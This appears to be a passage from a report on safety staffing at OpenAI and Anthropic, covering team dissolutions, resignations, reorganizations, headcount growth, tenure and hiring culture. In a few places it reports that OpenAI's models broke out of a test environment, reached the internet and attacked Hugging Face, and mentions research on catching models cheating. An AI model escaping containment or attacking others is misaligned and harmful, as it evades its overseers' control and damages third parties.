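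OpenAI continued Christiano's work on learning from human preferences after he left. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developers train it to give the kind of answer people prefer. Jan Leike, who had helped Christiano and Amodei develop the method in 2017 while at DeepMind, joined OpenAI in January 2021 to take over as lead of its alignment research. A year later, his team published InstructGPT, which applied the method to following instructions and led directly to ChatGPT.

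OpenAI did not find such a replacement for Olah. It published little on interpretability from spring 2021 until May 2023, while his new team at Anthropic became the best-known group in the field.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Training an AI with human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The team gave itself four years to solve this problem. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run many copies of it.

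Leike said the team had about 20 people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, spread over four years. That amount was fixed while the company's total was growing, so it would become a smaller share of the total over time. If the total tripled every year, the promised amount would equal under 7% of it after one year and about 2% after two.

The team apparently got much less than that. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

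Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever had led the board's attempt to remove Altman six months earlier, so he might have left anyway. Leike said publicly that he left because safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure days later, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its teams (Fortune, 2024).

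Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth 85% of his family's net worth as a result. Few people would give up that much, and former employees who signed could say little about why they had left until OpenAI released them from the agreements that May.

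John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took over the alignment work from Leike, left for Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage resigned in October, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. By then, OpenAI had lost five leaders of its safety work in about six months.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Brundage's AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. OpenAI dissolved the team when he left. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage arranged for some of the projects to go to Mission Alignment, a new team that Joshua Achiam was setting up.

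This handover was more careful than Superalignment's, but people still left afterwards. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage since joining in 2021, resigned a few weeks later. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she cited changes in workplace culture and doubts that she could still do the part of her job she thought most important. The departure of so many people who had shaped the company's culture also unsettled her.

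OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The small team had worked largely on explaining the company's purpose to employees and the public, while other groups at OpenAI carried on Superalignment's technical research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* therefore overstates the connection when it calls the team Superalignment's successor.

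### The reorganization of summer 2026

| Team | Dates | Leaders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike | Dissolved after both left |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Brundage | Dissolved when he resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Autumn 2024 to February 2026 | Achiam | Disbanded |
| Preparedness | From October 2023 | Several | Split up in July 2026, by one account; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
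| Safety Systems | Still exists | Weng, Heidecke, then Jain | Under a joint head of research and safety since summer 2026 |

Johannes Heidecke replaced Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. In the summer of 2026 he left too, after Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, merged the safety and research organizations. Both now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had now put its safety staff under a head of research twice in less than two years. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis, but by August the company was calling her its head of safety.

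The Preparedness team tested whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

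Like the other account, the Financial Times said that senior people in existing teams now handled each subject, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The two accounts differ on whether the people in charge of those subjects still form a team.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other senior people who left that summer: Achiam; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. Gizmodo joked about how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders.

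A few months before the merger, Olson counted roughly 200 full-time safety staff at OpenAI. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar were only 2% of that number, but all four held senior posts. OpenAI also keeps advertising for researchers. FirstIn found that the longest-running advert, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up since about June 2023. It has outlasted the Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams. An advert for an alignment researcher had been up for two years. Both may be standing invitations to apply, so they don't prove that the posts were empty.

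### What OpenAI loses when it dissolves a team

Reassigned staff already know the company, but they have to learn a new team's work. Suppose OpenAI dissolves a team of 20 after its two leads leave, and the other 18 people move to other teams. For the first three months, each does half as much work as an experienced colleague and takes up 15% of one colleague's time. The company would lose 18 × (0.5 + 0.15) × 0.25, or about 2.9 person-years of work, to the reassignments.

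A team of 20 puts in about 17 person-years over ten months, roughly the life of Superalignment, so the transfer takes about a sixth of the time the team had already put in, which isn't ruinous. The larger risk is that nobody else can use the team's work, because the experiments are half finished or nobody who remains knows why the team chose them.

Superalignment's publications give a rough idea of how much survived. In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an experiment on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. Small models stood in for people, and GPT-4 for a superhuman system. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled the training data, mistakes included, and the team trained GPT-4 on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap the stronger model had closed:

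share of gap recovered = (strong model trained by weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model).

A result of 0 means GPT-4 learned only to copy its supervisor, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm. With an adjustment that gave more weight to its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to the problem the team wanted to solve.

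About half of the paper's twelve authors left OpenAI in 2024, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI has not published a comparable follow-up. Leike and Collin Burns, another author, went to Anthropic, where they helped write a 2025 paper on getting good answers from a model without human labels.

Interpretability research continued at OpenAI. Leo Gao, also one of the twelve, stayed, and in June 2024, weeks after the team ended, he and his colleagues published a method for sorting the activity inside GPT-4 into 16 million patterns, some of which correspond to ideas that people recognize. He was still publishing on interpretability there in late 2025. Bowen Baker also stayed, and in March 2025 he published work on catching models cheating by reading their written reasoning.

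So the research mostly continued where the person leading it stayed. The reorganization probably did less damage than the resignations, since OpenAI dissolved the team only after both leads had left. But publications are uncertain evidence of this. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate. If he was right, some work may have continued without being published. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

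Advice and internal testing leave even less of a public record. The Preparedness team at least wrote its rules down, in a document that lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for and the safeguards each one requires. A new head can follow it from the first day. But it's harder to learn from it which alternatives the team rejected, and a new head who doesn't know that may relax a rule without realizing what it was for.

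### One safety team or safety staff everywhere

Chen justifies the 2026 merger by arguing that safety work should be part of developing a model from the beginning. He told WIRED that this would give it "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions". A separate team tends to see a model late, when it is nearly finished and expensive to change. Researchers who work alongside the developers can object to a training method before anyone has used it, and they pick up context that an outside reviewer would have to ask for.

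Critics reply that safety staff who report to research leaders have less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Their manager is also responsible for finishing models, so their work can gradually shift toward preparing for the next launch even if nobody orders them to ignore a risk.

Events since the merger offer some support for OpenAI. At the end of September it canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so its safety work could still stop a product. The separate Preparedness team still existed when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Neither case is conclusive, because OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by September, and the attack came from a test environment, which a team that assesses models may not have controlled.

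Dividing the work by subject is difficult because some problems fall under more than one. A model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company is both a cybersecurity problem and a case of AI acting against its developers' wishes. If each research leader looks at only one subject, Jain may be the only person whose job is to put the findings together. WIRED quotes someone at OpenAI as saying "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The quotation was part of the explanation for the merger, but a company that has grown this much would also be expected to need more coordination across its many teams.

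The best arrangement is probably to place most safety staff among the developers and keep a small separate group that can see all the results and take objections directly to the chief executive or the board. This costs more because some people will recheck others' work. Keeping the same arrangement for several years would also help. OpenAI has changed its structure so often that few safety staff can have worked under the same leader for two years.

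### Robinson's resignation

Robinson explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Over his three and a half years, that averages one every three and a half months. A new team member who took six months to become fully useful would have seen at least one launch in that time, and perhaps two.

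Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" and thought another rule would not fix it. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. He argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that they get bigger as the models become more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

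Robinson complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, though he did not blame his colleagues, whom he described as smart and hard-working. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this, but that people in other industries do.

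OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are sensible, and canceling Astra fits them. But they are mostly technical, and Robinson's criticism was about the pace of work. OpenAI could have addressed that criticism by saying how much time staff would get between launches.

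Robinson didn't say that fast hiring caused the trouble, and a company with long-serving staff can also rush from launch to launch. But nuclear operators depend on people who have practiced the same procedures for years, so rapid growth makes the culture he wanted harder to build. Robinson, who has now left OpenAI, was a veteran there after three and a half years.

### Bengio's call to leave, and the case for staying

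Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to people who work at frontier labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that the companies' leaders face pressure from shareholders and rivals, but he rejected their claims that America must get ahead of China and that each company must get ahead of the others.

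Bengio wrote that he had once played down the dangers himself so that he could keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks before, describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio offered LawZero as an alternative. He founded the nonprofit in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and it had just won more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments. He was open about wanting recruits, so he had an interest in persuading readers.

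He also conceded that lab employees have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is the main reason to stay. They can test a model before release and argue against releasing it if it fails. The companies make a similar argument for themselves. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. An employee who agrees may also think their replacement would be less experienced or less worried about the risks.

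That reasoning holds better for some people than for others. METR is short of research leads, so an experienced lead whom OpenAI has stopped listening to would probably do more good there. But if someone who tests unreleased models left, no outsider could take over the job, and a new hire would spend months learning it while OpenAI kept launching models.

The number of people who leave at once also matters. Campbell's resignation suggests that departures can encourage more departures, and the people most worried about safety are likely to be among the first to leave. If Bengio persuaded half of OpenAI's safety staff to resign, outside groups would struggle to absorb 100 newcomers in a year, and the remaining staff would have to train replacements while testing the next model. Bengio would answer that the resignations might slow the company down, which is what he wants, but they would do so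 only if OpenAI waited for the new staff to be ready before its next launch.

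## Anthropic: keeping a safety culture from a few founders to more than 5,000 staff

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their first hires came from the AI safety community. Anthropic now has 5,300 staff, most of whom have probably been there for less than a year. By comparison, Redwood had trouble managing 20 people after a year of fast hiring.

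### From seven founders to 5,300 staff

Seven people, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, Guo, Ao and colleagues count 14 people who followed Dario Amodei from OpenAI to the new company, including some of the other founders. The Information reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year.

The best recent staff figures come from the registration filing Anthropic made before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) quotes the filing's totals for the end of 2024 and for 30 September 2026. A press article from between those dates, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei spends up to 40% of his time* (first published in February 2026), gives a figure of 2,500.

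| Date | Employees in the whole company | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | Founders only |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | About 300 | The Information |
| November 2024 | About 950 | Dario Amodei |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | Registration filing |
| February 2026 | 2,500 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | Registration filing |

Other counts differ from these. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an outside estimate, gives 617 employees for 2023, twice The Information's figure. Fortune still reported 3,500 in mid-October 2026, two weeks after the date of the filing's count of 5,300. The filing is the safest source, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

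All these totals include salespeople, lawyers and product engineers. Figures for Anthropic's safety teams are scarce. Guo and colleagues name four research teams as of February 2026 but don't give their sizes: Interpretability, Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models. McAleese's 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, a figure that readers thought too low.

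Olson's March 2026 tally of safety staff gives a rough upper limit on their share of Anthropic's workforce. Excluding OpenAI and xAI, the tally comes to about 170 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about 7% of a company of 2,500.

Deep Ganguli was the only member of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team until Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, according to the press profile *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. The profile describes a group whose members know one another's families and are comfortable disagreeing. Anthropic has grown sixtyfold since early 2023. A team like this can keep its shared context through such growth, but its members will know a shrinking share of their colleagues.

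### The slowdown of 2024

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei said Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring on the principle that "talent density beats talent mass". He would choose a company of 100 people, all very able and committed to its mission, over a company of 1,000 in which only 200 are like that, even though the larger one has twice as much talent. He argued that a company needs fewer rules and spends less time on internal politics when everyone trusts each other's ability and motives.

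By his approximate figures, Anthropic had grown from 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, then to 900 or 950 in the next three. He thought something changed at around 1,000 people and wanted to be more careful from then on. Anthropic was focusing its hiring on senior people from other leading companies and on theoretical physicists, who learn fast.

Anthropic grew from 300 to 800 staff in seven or eight months, a pace that would multiply its size nearly fivefold in a year. Its slower pace, from 800 to 950 in three months, would still double its size in a year, which is rapid growth by the standards of most research organizations. But the filing's figure for the end of December is about the same as Amodei's for November, so hiring may have nearly stopped for a few weeks.

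Headcount growth sped up again after this period of restraint, averaging 170% a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026. Anthropic added about 50 people a month in the autumn of 2024 and has averaged more than 200 a month since. Each existing employee has still had fewer newcomers to absorb than in early 2024, because there are more employees to share the work.

Growing demand from customers is the most likely reason for the change. EconoTimes reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million a year to $6.6 million. A company whose sales grow that much faster than its staff will want more people to serve its customers. In September 2025 Anthropic also announced it would triple its staff outside the United States.

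Judging by the revenue figures, the onboarding load doesn't seem to have held the business back. But those figures are weak evidence about whether it has slowed research, since a popular product can bring in more money without any extra work from the interpretability team. Nobody has published figures for how much time Anthropic's safety researchers spend on new colleagues.

Amodei's principle is also about whom a company hires, not how long they stay. Later in the same interview, he said that experience is often a disadvantage in research, because newcomers more readily notice simple things that everyone else has overlooked. That may well be true of individual discoveries, but even a very able newcomer doesn't know which experiments failed last year or why the company adopted a particular safeguard.

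### Checking the estimate of nine months

Paul Kedrosky, an investor, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's median tenure was roughly nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that he worked this out from the company's age and its growth. The formula for a steadily growing group gives a similar answer. Headcount rose from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, or 1.75 years, so the continuous growth rate is

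r = ln(5,300 / 940) / 1.75 = 0.99 per year,

and if nobody leaves, median tenure is ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months. If 10% of staff leave each year and Anthropic replaces them, it falls to 7.6 months.

Hiring was not steady, though. If nobody left, median tenure is the time since headcount was half its present size, or 2,650. If Anthropic had 2,500 people in late February 2026, it passed 2,650 around the middle of March, and median tenure at the end of September was six and a half months. But Fortune's later figure was well behind the filing's, and the February figure may have been out of date too. In that case, Anthropic reached 2,650 earlier and the median is longer.

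Kedrosky's estimate is therefore plausible, if perhaps slightly high. A slowdown in hiring after September would have raised the median by the time he wrote. He started from much the same information as the formula, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Only Anthropic's staff records could establish the actual figure.

At this growth rate, about 63% of staff have been at the company for less than a year. At most 18% were there at the end of 2024, when Amodei was explaining the slowdown, and fewer than 2% were there at the start of 2023. Only a very small share of current staff therefore remember how Anthropic made its early decisions about safety.

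Most of the newcomers also cannot share the early staff's background. Anthropic added more than 4,300 people in 21 months, while McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the entire AI safety field in 2025. Even if Anthropic had hired all of them, about three-quarters of its recruits would have come from outside the field.

### Interviews about values

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview to judge whether they will fit in, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026, Axios). The company nominates employees to conduct the interviews, and they work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script. Candidates have to describe a moral dilemma they faced and how they dealt with it.

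One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Others recalled milder versions about safety measures that would reduce the company's revenue. Daniela Amodei has said Anthropic held culture interviews from its first day, but two former employees told Mills that earlier interviews did not include this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025.

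A source told Mills that Dario Amodei had begun to doubt whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic had less need to ask about this when it was small and its shares might never have been worth much. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that when the company went public, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price of $83.

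An interview is a weak test of motives when candidates can guess the right answer this easily. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One person wrote on Blind that they admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock fell to zero, and the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. A candidate who cared more about money might have said what the interviewer wanted to hear.

The interview may work better as a warning to candidates. Someone who can't stand talk of catastrophic risk will learn that Anthropic is the wrong employer and can go elsewhere before anyone has spent months training them. The interviews also take little staff time. Anthropic's headcount rises by about 2,500 a year, and holding five one-hour interviews for each added employee would take about seven people working full-time.

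In its early days, Anthropic asked some recruits whether they would pledge shares to charity. Ivan Vendrov, who joined in the autumn of 2022, recalls a recruiter asking if he would like to pledge two-thirds of his, as all the founders had done. He agreed, though he couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on his answer. Such a pledge shows more about a person's motives than an interview answer does, although the shares were worth far less then and he felt some pressure to sign.

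### Memos and talks

Once people have joined, much of what they learn about the company's purpose comes from Dario Amodei. In November 2026, The Washington Post described his long memos on Slack and his talks to all staff twice a month. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes the article at length. In a 2022 memo, Amodei estimated a 20 to 30% chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it.

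Dario Amodei gives talks to staff that employees call "Dario Vision Quests". He speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. A large fraction of the company attends in person or by video. He also answers questions and writes about the company's problems on Slack during the week, and tries to avoid the evasive language that companies often use.

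Dario Amodei estimates that he spends a third of his time, or perhaps 40%, on the company's culture. He can do this because he manages only his chief of staff. Everyone else reports to his sister Daniela, the company's president, according to *Dario Amodei only has 1 direct report, his chief of staff* (Fore, 2026).

Talks like these suit a fast-growing company because Amodei can address 5,000 people in the same time as 50. But if all 5,300 employees attended every talk, together they would spend about as many hours a year listening as 77 people spend at work. That is around 1.5% of the company's working time, which is reasonable if the talks keep thousands of newcomers from working against one another.

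But if Kedrosky is right about their tenure, half of the staff have heard fewer than about 20 of the talks. Staff also mostly hear what the chief executive thinks, so an engineer won't learn from a talk that another team tried the same method in the spring and gave up on it.

After a year at Anthropic, an employee who posts as drew_bent recalled a colleague who used to arrange a private conversation with every new hire. Anthropic has lately added about ten people each working day, so half-hour conversations with all of them would take five hours a day. The employee also wrote that most people they knew had changed roles at least a few times in the past year. Even those who stay may therefore have to keep learning a new team's work.

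AI tools can also reduce contact between colleagues. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said her team had started to find the work lonely because they were spending so much time with AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company responded with more team activities. An engineer who asks an agent instead of a colleague may get a faster answer, but the two engineers don't learn what each other is working on.

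### Do the interviews and talks work?

In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had done an "extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding the company together, and that everyone had faith that their colleagues were there for the right reason. By Mills's account, within six months Amodei himself doubted that some of them were. A chief executive is also badly placed to judge employees' motives, since few will tell him that they came for the money.

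The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people who knew the company's culture. Its article is better evidence because several of them were current or former employees. It found that people inside Anthropic treat several beliefs as obvious: AI will surpass humans, the United States must limit China's progress, and Claude might be conscious. So the memos and talks do seem to pass on Amodei's opinions.

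A good safety culture takes more than agreement with the chief executive. A research culture includes habits of criticism, which may weaken if newcomers learn the conclusions without learning to question them. An employee who left in 2026 told the Post that colleagues thought it responsible for Anthropic to gain more power because Anthropic would use that power responsibly. A hiring manager jokingly described the culture interview to a rejected candidate as an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

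Comparing people who joined before and after the rapid hiring would give better evidence. Anthropic could anonymously ask both groups whether they would report a safety problem that might delay a launch, and whether they knew anyone who had. It would be a good sign if newcomers were as willing to report problems as veterans. But the interviews and talks would not be the only reason, because Anthropic's reputation also attracts people who already care about safety.

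Amodei uses that reputation by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited gave such a reason. It's hard to know how many meant it, since they were talking to their new boss.

### Strain at 40 people and at 5,000

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Vendrov's memories of Anthropic's early days make the obvious explanation, that newcomers diluted the culture, less convincing.

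*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023. About 40 people worked in the office when Vendrov arrived. At lunch, somebody said they were all there because they worried that AI could wipe out humanity. One of Vendrov's teammates replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

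Vendrov had expected to help decide how to put Anthropic's AI to beneficial use. He found that others had mostly made those decisions already, and that the company was trying to fund larger models and more research by seeking customers for dull tasks such as automated customer support. He also doubted that Anthropic's main approach to alignment would work on much more capable systems. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on what he believed in, the manager suggested that he work longer hours so that he could do that too.

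Vendrov also reported that his colleagues were brilliant and that the leaders responded well to criticism. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov kept losing arguments about the company's direction and concluded that he needed better arguments, while he felt instinctively that Anthropic wasn't doing what mattered.

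He is cautious about how much his account shows. He was one person in a junior job, and he took few notes, so he reconstructed the conversations from memory. He mostly remembered the emotional moments. He also left out anything that would violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and he says he has little idea what Anthropic is like now.

Even with those caveats, his account suggests that safety and commerce were in tension before the company had 100 people. An employee could feel unable to change the company's direction even when the founders worked down the corridor, so growth may have made the problem worse but can't have been its original cause.

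The decisions that outside critics object to most are also hard to blame on newcomers, because decisions this large would normally come from senior leaders, who have been there longest. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures, citing competition and the lack of regulation. The online discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes an earlier complaint that Anthropic's leaders let investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that did. Claude 3 came out in March 2024, when Anthropic had well under a fifth of its present staff.

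Growth could still have influenced them indirectly. A company with thousands of salaries to pay needs steady income, so its leaders may find it harder to turn down a profitable product. New staff who never heard the original promise are also less likely to object when the company drops it.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and made headlines around the world. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reported Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI.

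Coxon objected mainly to the race between companies, an objection Bengio quoted in his call to leave the labs. Better onboarding would not have addressed it, and slower hiring would have done so only if Anthropic had also slowed the development of its models.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He did not say how many. A company can lose outside allies while its own staff stay as concerned about safety as before, but Anthropic has recruited from the safety research community since it began. If safety researchers stop wanting to work there, the people who join instead may care less about safety, however carefully Anthropic interviews applicants.

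Public resignations are a poor guide to how many people leave. Another former employee, mrinank, wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that they were surprised at how widely their resignation letter spread. If 10% of Anthropic's staff left each year, it would lose 530 people annually, and almost all of them would leave without publishing a letter. Some may have had the same worries as Coxon, and others may have found a job closer to home.

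### The case that the culture has survived

Anthropic told Nolan that it wants to get companies to compete on safety by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. "We remain true to our vision," a spokesperson said. The reply does not address the former employees' point about growth, which Anthropic could have answered with the results of a staff survey or the share of its staff who work on safety.

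The company's actions are better evidence. It refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Mills points out that neither decision clearly cost it money overall, since Claude became the most downloaded app in America after the dispute with the military. But Anthropic's leaders couldn't have been sure of that when they refused.

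On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay that long matters in a close race, and it came when new shareholders might have expected the company to speed up. Its effect on risk may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

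Anthropic's safety teams also continue to publish. Guo and colleagues counted more than 60 papers from the four research teams by February 2026. The teams therefore did not turn entirely to product work, though a cumulative total cannot show whether researchers became more or less productive as the company grew.

Senior staff still talk openly about catastrophe. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing automated AI development. The letter is weaker evidence about Anthropic because its signatories came from several companies and chose to sign.

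Anthropic has kept its top leaders much better than OpenAI has. All seven founders were still at Anthropic in late 2024, and Olah was still leading interpretability research in early 2026. A newcomer to the interpretability team can therefore ask the person who started the work why it took the direction it did.

Share-based pay makes this evidence harder to interpret. It accounted for nearly three-quarters of the increase in Anthropic's personnel costs between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Fore cites an estimate that 598 employees besides the founders each held a stake worth more than $100 million when the company went public. They had a strong reason to stay until then, whatever they thought of the culture. Kedrosky also expects a divide between earlier employees, who got their shares cheaply, and newer ones, who got them at much higher prices.

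Anthropic's sale of shares to the public makes it easier for its longest-serving staff to leave, because they can afford to and will no longer have to wait for the sale. If most of the early safety researchers are still there in two years, that will be much stronger evidence of their commitment than their having stayed until November 2026.

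## Anthropic's hiring records: how the mix of jobs changed

Anthropic has hired thousands of people since early 2025, but a shrinking share of its technical recruits are junior, according to company figures published in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The figures cover the whole company without separating out the safety teams, so they describe those teams' workplace better than the teams themselves.

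### What the study measured

Wilmers and colleagues drew on employment records, AI usage logs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack messages and interviewers' scorecards. They also interviewed 17 employees to help explain the numbers. The figures for junior staff cover March 2025 to June 2026, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean programmers' forum that summarized the study.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
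|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Junior share of non-technical hires | Little different | 26% |
| Technical teams' share of all staff | 61% | 56% |

The median employee's meeting time rose 20% in a year, and that of technical staff who don't manage anyone rose 16%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length.

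By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and for 19 hours in the research organization. An agent here is a copy of Claude that carries out a task with many steps, such as writing and testing code. Wilmers and colleagues counted only sessions that employees directed themselves, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They counted each agent's hours separately, so an employee who runs ten agents at once for an hour adds ten hours to the total. They estimated employees' hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week, so the true ratio is lower if staff work longer than that. The ratio shows how heavily staff use agents, but it doesn't measure how much of the work agents do, because nobody knows how much human work an agent hour replaces.

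Anthropic published charts and totals but not the records behind them, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also sells the product whose effects it was measuring.

### A smaller share of a larger number

The number of junior technical staff has grown even though their share has fallen. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If 61% of them were technical and 21% of those were junior, it had about 120 junior technical staff. The latest shares and the September 2026 headcount of 5,300 give about 415. The dates of the shares and headcounts don't match exactly, but the number has probably more than tripled. The number of technical staff above junior level grew more than fivefold, from about 450 to 2,550.

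The number of junior people Anthropic hires each month may hardly have changed. Wilmers and colleagues write that the company tripled in a year, so it had about 1,770 staff in the autumn of 2025. It added roughly 90 people a month in the first nine months of 2025 and 290 a month over the following year. With hiring three times as fast and the junior share a third as large, Anthropic would still be hiring about 15 junior technical people a month. This estimate is rough because it uses net additions rather than hires.

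That number may soon fall. By June 2026, only 6% of technical job postings were for juniors, and junior postings had dropped especially sharply since December 2025. Some of the decline among existing staff may reflect promotions, though, since a junior engineer who moves up a grade is no longer counted as junior.

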